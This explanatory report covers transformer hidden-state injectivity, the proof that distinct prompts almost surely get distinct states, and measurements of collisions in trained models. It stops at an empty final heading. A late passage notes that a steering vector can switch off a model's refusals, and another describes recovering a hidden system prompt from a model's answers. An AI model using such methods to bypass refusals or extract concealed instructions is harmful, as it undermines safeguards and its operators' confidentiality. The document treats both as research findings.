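# Whether transformer hidden states preserve distinct inputs, and what similarity between them shows about lost information

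## What it means for a hidden state to keep or lose its input

A transformer is a type of neural network that turns an input, such as text or an image, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The lists computed between input and output are called hidden states, and it is not obvious how much of the input they retain. If two different inputs produce exactly the same hidden state, nothing that uses that state alone can tell them apart. If the two states differ only in the fifth decimal place, it is harder to say whether the distinction has been lost. People often take a high similarity score between two states as a sign that the network has lost whatever distinguished the inputs, but whether this is right depends a good deal on what "lost" means.

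### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The sequence of tokens is the prompt. The model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main steps. In the attention step, every position takes in a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that the model computes for each prompt. Then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results to the vectors that came in. It also rescales vectors to keep their numbers in a manageable range, which is called normalisation.

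A hidden state is the vector for one position at one layer, so a 30-layer model has 3,000 of them for a 100-token prompt. In decoder-only models, the usual kind of language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the state at a given position therefore depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. If each word is one token, "The cat sat down" and "The cat sat up" have identical states at their first three positions in every layer, and their states can differ only at the fourth.

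Most of the theory concerns the last-token state, the hidden state at the final position, because it is the only one that the whole prompt can influence and the model predicts the next token from it. Requiring two prompts to differ in this state is also stricter than requiring them to differ in their full sets of states. If their last-token states differ at some layer, their full sets at that layer differ too, but the full sets can differ even when the last-token states are identical.

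### Why the question looks open

A function is injective, or one-to-one, if it never sends two different inputs to the same output, meaning $f(x) \neq f(y)$ whenever $x \neq y$. Two different inputs with the same output form a collision.

Many parts of a transformer are not injective, meaning that they can give the same output for different inputs. One standard form of normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread, so it gives the same result for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13), which differ only in their mean. The activation function ReLU, a non-linear step in many networks, replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −5 both become zero. Attention averages, so it can give the same result for 2 and 4 as for 3 and 3. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a common assumption that the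 whole network must therefore discard information.

All of these collisions use numbers chosen freely from a continuous range, but a language model's inputs are token sequences. With a finite vocabulary $V$ and a maximum length $K$, there are $|V| + |V|^2 + \dots + |V|^K$ possible prompts. That total is very large but finite, and von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, stresses that the finiteness is crucial. A function can be many-to-one on a continuous space and still give a different output for every member of a finite subset.

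Suppose a toy attention layer reads two positions, each holding a 0 or a 1, and keeps only a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) collide because both give 0.5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the four possible inputs give 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, so none collide. This average is still many-to-one on arbitrary real numbers, but it loses nothing on the four inputs that can occur. If both weights are positive and add up to 1, only equal weights cause a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues prove something similar for real architectures. Under certain assumptions, different prompts get different last-token states for all parameter values outside a set of measure zero.

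People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether a transformer is invertible. Badger (2026) says in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that the architecture is not invertible as a map on arbitrary vectors, but is almost guaranteed to be invertible on a finite dataset, where the test is only whether there are as many distinct outputs as distinct inputs.

### Strict and soft injectivity

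Strict injectivity, as defined above, means that no two different inputs get exactly the same state, though their states may be arbitrarily close. In this report, soft injectivity is the stronger property that the states of any two different inputs are further apart than a stated tolerance, such as the size of a rounding error or of the noise in a system.

Take four inputs whose hidden states are single numbers, that is, points on a line.

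| Input | State | State rounded to two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.501 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.900 | 0.90 |

The four states are all different, so the map passes the strict test. It fails the soft test with a tolerance of 0.01 because B and C are only 0.001 apart. B and C also become the same number after rounding.

The quantity that matters here is the separation margin, the smallest distance between the states of any two different inputs:

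$$m = \min_{s \neq s'} \lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert$$

On a finite set, strict injectivity means $m > 0$ and soft injectivity at tolerance $\tau$ means $m > \tau$. Von Strauss shows that the states stay distinct if each moves by less than $m/2$, because even the two closest states together move less than the distance $m$ between them. This limit is exact, since the two closest states can meet at their midpoint if each moves by $m/2$.

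Rounding is one such disturbance. Rounding each of a vector's $d$ entries to the nearest multiple of $\delta$ moves the vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so a step smaller than $m/\sqrt{d}$ is guaranteed to cause no collisions. In the example, $d = 1$ and $m = 0.001$, so a step of 0.01 is ten times too coarse for the guarantee. For a vector with 4,096 entries, the step would have to be below $m/64$. A coarser step may still cause no collisions. If B and C had been at 0.5045 and 0.5055, still 0.001 apart, the 0.01 step would have rounded them to 0.50 and 0.51.

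A margin also means little without a scale. Multiplying all four states by 1,000 raises the margin to 1, which is large enough to make rounding to two decimals harmless, but the states contain no new information about the inputs. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, faced this problem when they trained networks with a penalty for placing distant inputs too close together. A network could avoid the penalty by scaling up all of its outputs, so they added a second penalty for stretching distances.

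"Soft injectivity" has no settled definition. *Contextualized Messages Boost Graph Representations* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced "soft-injective" functions for networks that process graphs, in a more permissive sense than the one used here. The user picks a measure of how dissimilar two inputs are, and the function may place distinct inputs close together exactly when that measure rates them as similar. It may even merge them if the measure puts their difference at zero. *Can we ease the Injectivity Bottleneck on Lorentzian Manifolds* (2025) restates the idea as mapping distinct inputs to sufficiently different outputs, which is nearer to the sense used here. Zhan and colleagues have a related condition, $(\delta, \epsilon)$-separation, which requires any two inputs at least $\delta$ apart to have outputs more than $\epsilon$ times as far apart as the inputs. That condition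 compares distances before and after the map, whereas the soft test here uses only distances between states.

### Three questions about a pair of states

Given the hidden states of two different inputs, one can ask:

1. Do the states differ at all?
2. Do they differ by more than the tolerance?
3. Can a particular reader use the difference?

A reader is anything that takes the hidden state as input. It might be the model's own later layers, a second network, or a probe, which is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to see what it can predict from them.

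Two states that differ by more than the tolerance are distinct, but beyond that, one answer does not determine another. A reader that multiplies its input by 1,000 turns 0.500 and 0.501 into 500 and 501, so it can easily distinguish the pair that failed the soft test, provided that it receives the states before any rounding. A reader that checks only whether the state exceeds 0.3 treats B and D alike, though they are 0.4 apart. So neither the distance between two states nor a proof that it is above zero shows whether a reader uses the difference. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) takes it as established that hidden states leak a great deal about their inputs, but leaves open how the recoverable part relates to the directions in the state that the model uses for prediction.

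### Why an injective map loses no Shannon information

Mutual information is a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input $X$ and a state $T$, it is $I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$, where the entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input before seeing the state and $H(X \mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the map from inputs to states is injective, the state determines the input, so $H(X \mid T) = 0$ and $I(X;T) = H(X)$. With four equally likely inputs, the unrounded states in the table carry all 2 bits. Rounding makes B and C indistinguishable, which leaves 1.5 bits.

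This calculation does not use the distance between states. The unrounded states would still carry 2 bits whether B and C were 0.001 or 0.000000001 apart.

Overlooking this led to a long dispute about whether neural networks "compress" their inputs. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that a network's layers lose information about the input in a late phase of training. They computed mutual information after sorting each unit's output into bins.

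Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment on the same kind of small network, with 4,096 equally likely input patterns and 30 bins per unit. They saw the same fall in information when the units used tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When they switched the hidden units to ReLU, the measured information rose throughout training. They attribute the fall with tanh to weights growing during training, which pushes the outputs towards the two ends of the range until nearly all of them land in one of two bins. A unit whose output is always in one of two bins can provide only about 1 bit of measured information. The binning was only part of the measurement, and the network itself had no binning or noise during or after training.

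Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a finite set of inputs and a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, the map from inputs to states is injective for all but a negligible set of weights. The true mutual information in the disputed experiment therefore stayed at $\ln 4096$, about 8.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), throughout training. When they made the bins smaller, the measured values moved towards that constant.

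Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the falling curves tracked clustering, in which the states of inputs from the same class draw together during training. They also built networks that add random noise to every hidden layer. In these networks, mutual information can actually fall, because states that are closer together than the scale of the noise become hard to distinguish. In the terms above, the original experiments measured a failure of soft injectivity at a tolerance set by the bin width, but reported it as a loss of information.

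Later work did not establish the stronger claim. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression with improved estimators, but these still relied on binning or added noise. The geometry of the states is less settled. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) reports that a review by Geiger found the literature inconclusive on whether the states form clusters or the whole set of them shrinks in scale.

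The injectivity argument of Goldfeld and colleagues requires strictly increasing activation functions, so it does not apply directly to transformers, which need a separate proof. ReLU is flat for all negative numbers and can produce true collisions, while GELU, a smooth function common in language models, decreases before it increases.

### Usable information

Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the limits of this assumption with encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages contain the enemy's plans by Shannon's measure, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to anyone who cannot break the cipher.

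Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the predictor's input, for instance a hidden state, and $Y$ is what it predicts. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average error that any predictor in the family can reach with access to $X$, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest average error without access to $X$. If the family contains every possible predictor, the formula equals Shannon's mutual information.

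The four points can show the gap. Let $Y$ be a yes-or-no label, with "yes" for A and C and "no" for B and D. The unrounded states determine the label, so they hold the full 1 bit about it. But the labels alternate along the line, so a reader that can make only one cut, and give one probability on each side, cannot fully separate "yes" from "no". Its best option is to split off A or D and give the other three points an intermediate probability, which yields about 0.31 bits. A reader that can make three cuts gets the full bit from the same states.

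Processing can also increase usable information, although it cannot increase Shannon information about the input. If a later layer moved C next to A, one cut would be enough, and the usable information for the one-cut reader would rise from 0.31 bits to 1, even though the layer added no new information. Decryption likewise increases the usable information in the intercepted messages. A property of the input may therefore be far easier to read from a deep layer than from the raw tokens.

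Badger's third sense of "invertible" is also practical. A model counts as invertible only if someone can find the inverse map with a feasible amount of computation, which Badger sets at around 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor. By that standard, Badger concludes that the last-token states of language models retain rather little of their input. The same paper also calls those models invertible on any finite dataset. The two conclusions are compatible because only the first depends on how much computation is available to find the inverse.

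## The proof that different prompts almost always get different hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues presented their proof at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. A model can give two different prompts the same last-token state, but under certain assumptions, the probability that random initialisation or ordinary training produces such a model is zero.

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $r(s;\theta)$ for the last-token state of prompt $s$ at the final layer. If $\theta_T$ is the result of $T$ training steps from a random start, the theorem is

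$$\Pr\big[\text{there are prompts } s \neq s' \text{ with } r(s;\theta_T) = r(s';\theta_T)\big] = 0.$$

The probability is over the model's random initialization, so "almost always" means that in almost every model, no two different prompts get the same hidden state. The same holds at earlier layers, because the first few layers of a transformer are themselves a smaller transformer.

### A model with two parameters

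Let the two weights in the previous section's toy attention layer be any real numbers $a$ and $b$. This gives a toy model with two parameters, in which the state of a prompt is $a s_1 + b s_2$ and each token is a 0 or a 1. The prompts (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the states $a$ and $b$, and the squared distance between them is

$$h(a,b) = (a-b)^2.$$

Each possible model is a point in a plane, and the two prompts collide only on the line $a = b$. The four possible prompts form six pairs, whose collisions lie on four lines: $a = 0$, $b = 0$, $a = b$ and $a = -b$. Lines have no area, so drawing $a$ and $b$ independently from a bell curve has zero probability of landing on one. Such a set has measure zero, but it can still contain points, as the earlier collision with equal weights shows.

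A language model has billions of parameters, and its states depend on them in a far more complicated way. The proof has to show that the collision sets are still this thin.

### Why collisions cannot fill a region

Fix two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and let

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly where the two prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues first show that the last-token state is a real-analytic function of the parameters, which makes $h$ real-analytic too. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series, which is like a polynomial that may have infinitely many terms. Such a function is so rigid that its values on any small region fix its values everywhere. If it is zero throughout a small region, it is zero everywhere. A known theorem makes this stronger: a real-analytic function on the whole parameter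 space is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

Functions that involve ReLU don't always behave this way. If the toy model's state were $\text{ReLU}(a s_1 + b s_2)$, all four prompts would have the state 0 whenever $a$ and $b$ were both negative, and such pairs make up a quarter of the $(a, b)$ plane.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that a transformer is analytic by checking its parts. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. Looking up a token's vector amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, divides exponentials by a positive sum. Layer normalisation divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the vector's entries and the small constant $\varepsilon > 0$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Only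 the causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later ones, needs to be reformulated. Programmers usually implement it by adding minus infinity to some scores, which is not an analytic operation. Multiplying the exponentiated scores by 0 or 1 and then rescaling each row is analytic and gives the same attention weights.

Many of these parts are many-to-one, but they are still analytic. For example, $x^2$ is analytic even though it gives the same output for 3 and −3. The proof depends on how the state of a fixed prompt changes with the parameters.

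### Parameters that separate two prompts

The remaining step is to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere. This takes only one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states, even if real models look nothing like it. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting for every pair of prompts.

Suppose first that the prompts have different last tokens, as in "The cat sat down" and "The cat sat up", with one token per word. Each layer adds its results to the vectors that came in, so if we set all the parameters in the layers to zero, the vectors pass through unchanged. The last-token state is then the vector for the last token plus the vector for its position. We can make the states differ by setting the position vectors to zero and giving "down" and "up" different vectors. If the prompts have different lengths, we can instead set the token vectors to zero and give the two final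 positions different vectors.

The harder case is a pair such as "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down", which have the same length and the same last token. The difference can reach the last position only through attention. The construction uses one attention head (a unit that computes its own set of attention weights) in the first layer and switches off everything else.

1. Choose three perpendicular vectors $e$, $p$ and $q$ of length 1, each with entries that add up to zero so that normalisation only rescales them. Give "cat" and "down" the token vector $e$ and every other token the zero vector. Use $p$ as the vector for position 2, where the prompts first differ, and $q$ for the last position. Position 2 now holds $e + p$ in the "cat" prompt and only $p$ in the "dog" prompt, while the last position holds $e + q$ in both.
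2. Set the head so that the last position looks for the direction $p$. Only position 2 contains it, so only position 2 gets a non-zero attention score. Scaling up the scores makes its share of the attention as close to 1 as desired.
3. Let the head copy how much of $e$ it finds. In the "cat" prompt, it finds a substantial amount at position 2, and in the "dog" prompt it finds none.
4. Write the result into the first entry of the last position's vector. The remaining layers pass it on unchanged.

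If the head puts 90% of its attention on position 2 in the "cat" prompt and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, it returns about 0.93 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", as fractions of the amount of $e$ at position 2 in the "cat" prompt. The small remainder comes from the last position, which also contains $e$ and still gets a little attention. The construction works only if the second prompt's differing token is not the same as the shared last token. If it is, swapping the roles of the two prompts solves the problem.

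So $h$ is not zero everywhere, and any given pair of prompts collides only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many prompts, so there are finitely many pairs. The probability that at least one pair collides is at most the sum of the pairs' separate probabilities, which is zero because each of them is zero.

### Why training does not create collisions

An argument about random parameters does not automatically apply after training, because training changes the parameters systematically. In the toy model, suppose that training minimises the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)^2$, which is lowest when (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the same state. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With step size $\eta$, one step multiplies the gap $a - b$ by $1 - 2\eta$. At $\eta = 0.5$, a single step moves every starting point exactly onto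 the collision line, even though the loss is analytic and the start is random.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore have to show that training a transformer does not flatten parameter space in this way. One step is the map

$$\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the standard cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token. The determinant of this map's matrix of derivatives measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes. Where it is not zero, the step is locally reversible and cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. In the toy model, the determinant is $1 - 2\eta$ everywhere, which is why $\eta = 0.5$ is fatal.

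For a transformer the determinant is again an analytic function of the parameters, so one point where it is not zero is enough. Nikolaou and colleagues compute it with every parameter set to zero and get

$$\det D\phi(0) = \left(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2\right)^d.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the hidden state, and $w$ is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. The norm of $w$ is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1. A training step therefore turns one continuous distribution of parameters into another, and the collision set still has probability zero. The same argument applies to each later step, so the result holds after any finite number of steps, whether training uses small batches or the full dataset.

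Two hidden states can remain different after any finite number of steps and still collide in the limit. With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the gap in the toy model by 0.8. After 100 steps, the states still differ, but the gap is only about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ of its original size.

### Assumptions and failure cases

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Finite vocabulary and maximum prompt length | Leaves finitely many pairs of prompts |
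| Analytic activation functions | Makes each collision set either everything or negligible |
| Exact real-number arithmetic | Keeps the computed states analytic, which rounding would not |
| A learned vector for each position, at least one attention head per layer and $d \geq 4$ | Allows the constructions that separate two prompts |
| Random initialisation from a distribution with a density | Gives sets of measure zero a probability of zero |
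| Finitely many gradient steps, with sizes between 0 and 1 | Stops training from flattening parameter space |

Nikolaou and colleagues construct collisions in two ways. The first gives two tokens exactly the same vector, so swapping one for the other never changes any state. The second gives two positions the same vector and tunes the remaining weights to suppress other signals about position. Both require exact coincidences between parameters, which have probability zero when the parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. A developer who adds several new tokens to a vocabulary and initializes them all with the same vector would create the first kind of collision, at least until training separated them.

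Models that fall outside the assumptions may or may not have collisions. A post on the Lozeve blog explaining the theorem concludes that models with ReLU or quantisation will not be injective, but this does not follow. In the ReLU version of the toy model, collisions have positive probability, but all four states are different whenever $a$ and $b$ are positive and unequal.

Some common practices fall outside the proof's assumptions. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all of them use analytic activation functions. But the list includes Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-V3, which are mixture-of-experts models. In these, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. A slight change in the parameters can abruptly change which networks it selects, so the model as a whole is not analytic, even if its activation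 functions are.

The theorem also assumes that the initial parameters have a joint probability density, but they don't if some start at fixed values, and developers commonly start biases at 0 and normalisation scale factors at 1. The argument at initialisation still holds, because the constructions above work with those values, but the argument about training would need an extra step. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent and its mini-batch forms, whereas developers usually train large models with Adam or a similar method, which adjusts each update using averages of past gradients.

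Position matters most, because it can produce real collisions. Llama and Mistral models use rotary embeddings instead of adding a vector for each position. These embeddings rotate the vectors that determine attention scores by an angle that depends on position. Suppose such a model reads one token repeated $n$ times, with nothing before it. Every position starts with the same vector. Attention then averages identical vectors with weights that add up to 1, so it returns that same vector whatever the weights are. All positions stay identical through every layer, and the last-token state is the same for one copy of the token as for a hundred, so $h$ is zero everywhere. The special start token that these models normally receive before the text breaks the symmetry, because the average then includes a different vector.

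### A positive distance with no minimum size

The theorem guarantees a positive separation margin between hidden states, but the proof doesn't show whether that margin is 1 or $10^{-100}$. The theorem therefore establishes strict injectivity but doesn't settle soft injectivity at any tolerance.

In the toy model, if $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the probability that they are equal is zero, but the probability that they are within 0.001 of each other is about 0.0006. This is because the points where $a = b$ form a line in the plane, which has no area, while the points where $a$ and $b$ are within 0.001 of each other form a thin strip with positive area.

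For long prompts, simple geometry even forces some states to be close. Suppose that the states of $N$ prompts all lie in a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, and let $m$ be their separation margin. Balls of radius $m/2$ around the states cannot overlap, and comparing volumes gives

$$m \leq \frac{2R}{N^{1/d} - 1}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, prompts of 8,192 tokens and states of 4,096 numbers, $N^{1/d}$ is $50{,}000^2$, or 2.5 billion. In any model of that size, at least one pair of states must be within about $8 \times 10^{-10} R$ of each other. This bound applies only to the closest pair among all possible token sequences, most of which are gibberish. Typical prompts can be much further apart. Only measurement can show how far, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for collisions.

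### Is the theorem trivial?

The Lozeve post also questions the theorem's importance. The inputs form a discrete set, while the outputs lie in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, so it would be surprising if any reasonable function sent two inputs to exactly the same point. The post adds that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are very likely to be nearly perpendicular, which makes collisions even less likely.

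The objection is largely right about strict injectivity, which does not even require high dimensions. If each prompt were assigned a single random number between 0 and 1, the probability that any two prompts shared a number would be zero. The theorem also applies to an untrained transformer with random weights, so it cannot show that a trained model has learned to represent anything, or that training made its states more informative.

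Even if almost any function gives different prompts different states, a particular architecture can still force two prompts to share one. A model that represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same state, whatever its parameters and number of dimensions. The rotary model that reads only repetitions of one token has the same problem. The proof therefore has to rule out any symmetry in the transformer architecture that forces two prompts together, which the constructions with "down" and "cat" do. The calculation about training is also necessary, as the toy model with $\eta = 0.5$ shows.

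High dimensionality is a weaker reason to expect hidden states to be far apart than to expect them to be distinct. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for a huge number of well-separated vectors, but the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length and eventually exceeds that number. Generic functions can therefore map different prompts to nearly identical hidden states, even though they avoid exact collisions no matter how crowded the space becomes.

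Nikolaou and colleagues come closest to a reply when they explain the purpose of their result. They present it as a challenge to the common assumption that transformers discard information, and they count the shift from studying maps between vectors to studying maps from token sequences as part of their contribution. They also distinguish it from older results on what transformers can represent in principle. Their theorem is about what standard training almost surely produces, and they do not claim that transformers can represent only injective functions. This answers someone who believed that normalisation or attention must erase part of the prompt, but it does not make the theorem more informative about what a particular model has learned.

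Nikolaou and colleagues also draw a lesson for interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. They argue that when a probe fails to find something in a last-token state, it is not because the information is missing. Under the theorem's assumptions, this is correct for Shannon information about the prompt. But it would be equally correct for an untrained model, where a failed probe would be unsurprising. The failure can still show that the information is hard for that kind of probe to use.

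### Injectivity of the whole set of states

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already proved a related result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives different prompts different full sets of hidden states. If two prompts differ at position $t$, their states at position $t$ differ. For "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down", this means the states at position 2 differ, but the last-token states could still be identical. The later theorem is stronger in this respect, and it also covers training, whereas the earlier result holds only at initialisation.

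The two papers draw nearly opposite lessons from injectivity. Nikolaou and colleagues see it as a sound basis for interpreting hidden states, while Sutter and colleagues see it as part of the reason one method of interpretation, causal abstraction, can become uninformative. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. A researcher looks for a map that matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's hidden states, then changes those parts and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

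If every layer keeps all inputs distinct, and the researcher may use a map of any complexity, the map itself can create the match with an algorithm by identifying the input from the state and rearranging the information to fit. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under this and other mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network. In experiments, they got nearly perfect matches even with randomly initialised networks on two standard tasks: judging whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

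Their learned maps also worked on held-out data, so the result was not just memorisation. They recommend deciding case by case how complex a map to allow. Using only linear maps makes sense if there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise the researcher has to trade accuracy against complexity. Because injectivity guarantees that a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input, we learn little about the network when such a map succeeds.

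### Do different prompts also give different outputs?

Two prompts can get the same answer from a model even when their hidden states differ. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.91 after one prompt and 0.90 after another will usually answer "yes" to both, even though the two output distributions are different. Many people objected to the theorem because chatbots often give the same answer to different questions. According to the Lozeve post, thousands of users posted screenshots of ChatGPT as supposed counterexamples.

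Whether the full distributions identify the prompt is a better question. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that they do under mild conditions on the model's parameters. They consider a model that answers a range of queries while following a hidden system prompt $s^*$, an instruction placed before the conversation. Someone who knows the model and sees its answers can test another system prompt $s$ by how much probability it gives to those answers. On average, the loss is

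$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big),$$

where $x$ is a query and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are the same. The true prompt therefore has the lowest possible loss. Hu and colleagues prove that under their conditions no other prompt matches it, which means that no other prompt gives the same distributions of answers across the queries.

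This result assumes unlimited, unfiltered answers sampled from the model's full distribution. Hu and colleagues had only 10,000 filtered samples per dataset, each a number sequence from a model instructed to love a particular animal. On held-out samples, the true prompts had an average loss of 0.410, and the prompts their search method found had an average loss of 0.437. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other search methods never found the right animal, so extracting the hidden instruction from the answers depended heavily on the search method.

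### States that no prompt produces

Even if the map from prompts to hidden states is injective, it misses most of its target space, because finitely many prompts produce only finitely many states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, apply this to activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's hidden states as it runs to change its behaviour. A single well-chosen vector can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues ask whether any prompt could have produced the steered states.

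They adapt the proof of injectivity by replacing the distance between two prompts' states with the distance between one prompt's state and another's steered state. This distance is also analytic, so once they find parameters that make it positive, matches have probability zero. The result holds for random steering vectors and, if each set has at least two prompts, for the usual kind. The usual kind is the average state over one set of prompts minus the average over a contrasting set. With only one prompt in each set, the vector would be the difference between two natural states, and adding it to one would reproduce the other. If someone chooses a vector to force a match at one position, the states almost surely differ again at the next.

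Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with steering is not in itself evidence that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. That is a reasonable warning for safety tests, since most users can only type text. But the theorem does not show that no prompt could produce the same behaviour. Adding random noise of size $10^{-9}$ to a hidden state would also almost surely produce a state that no prompt matches exactly, and it would hardly ever change what the model does. A prompt only needs to get close enough to the steered state to produce the same behaviour, and the proof does not show whether any prompt does. Mishra and colleagues tested this in three models by trying to recover a prompt from the steered states and by trying prompts filled with examples of the desired behaviour. Neither approach came close to the steered states, which is some evidence that prompts can't, but the searches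 covered only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

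## Counting collisions and measuring distances in trained models

The proof does not establish how far apart the states of different prompts are, so researchers have measured the distances in trained models. Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, two large mixed collections (C4 and the Pile) and Python code on GitHub. They computed each text's last-token state at every layer, compared all pairs of texts (about 5 billion), and found no collisions.

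Exact equality is an awkward test for numbers that a computer has already rounded. They therefore counted a pair as a collision if every entry of one vector matched the other to within about one part in 100,000. They also compared the distances with a threshold of $10^{-6}$, which is a different criterion. For vectors with 4,096 entries close to 1, the first test would accept a distance of up to about 0.00064, hundreds of times the threshold. No pair met either criterion. These are the smallest distances between any two texts:

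| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The last-layer figures are a little uncertain, because the same paper gives different minimums elsewhere, 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral. On these texts, Llama's first layer passes the test for soft injectivity at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and fails it at 0.01, and nothing about the model's later layers makes $10^{-6}$ the right tolerance to use.

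Finding no collisions among 5 billion pairs is limited evidence that a model keeps all prompts distinct, because a model that merges many prompts could give the same result. Suppose a model assigned every prompt at random to one of 100 billion states. Five billion pairs would then produce 0.05 collisions on average, so the search would probably find none. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $2 \times 10^{15}$ three-token prompts, so this model would merge a huge number of them.

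The measured distances are more informative, but they depend on which pairs are in the sample. A 512-token prompt has about 66 million neighbours that differ from it in exactly one token, and a random sample of texts will almost never contain one. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest pairs for Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically with a few extra line breaks at the end of one. The smallest distances therefore seem to come from the few near-duplicates that happened to be in the data, and a sample with many more of them could well have a smaller minimum.

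### Prompts with the same beginning or the same ending

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a more targeted test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B. They took the 10 prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting last-token states. Again they found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, but this number fits only Gemma. If we compare only continuations of the same prompt, Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives about 34 billion pairs per prompt, or 343 billion across all 10. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 13 billion in total.

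This test covers every possible one-token change, but only at the last position. A change is easiest to detect there because the new token's vector enters that position directly, and each layer adds to it. A related experiment measured distances in GPT-2 Small, using 100 prompts and 1,000 possible next tokens for each. The smallest distance between two continuations of a prompt averaged 1.85 at the first layer and 4.64 at the last. These are averages, so some prompts could have much closer pairs.

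A difference further back can reach the last position only through attention. To test whether such differences survive, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. The next token was always "dog", but the states remained distinct. The minimum distances between them in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.046, 0.733 and 6.227 at the first, middle and last layers, all larger than in the search over random texts. So texts with the same ending and the same predicted next token can still have different states. However, the openings were unrelated passages, and changing a single word 50 tokens back would be a much harder test.

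### Why distances grow with depth

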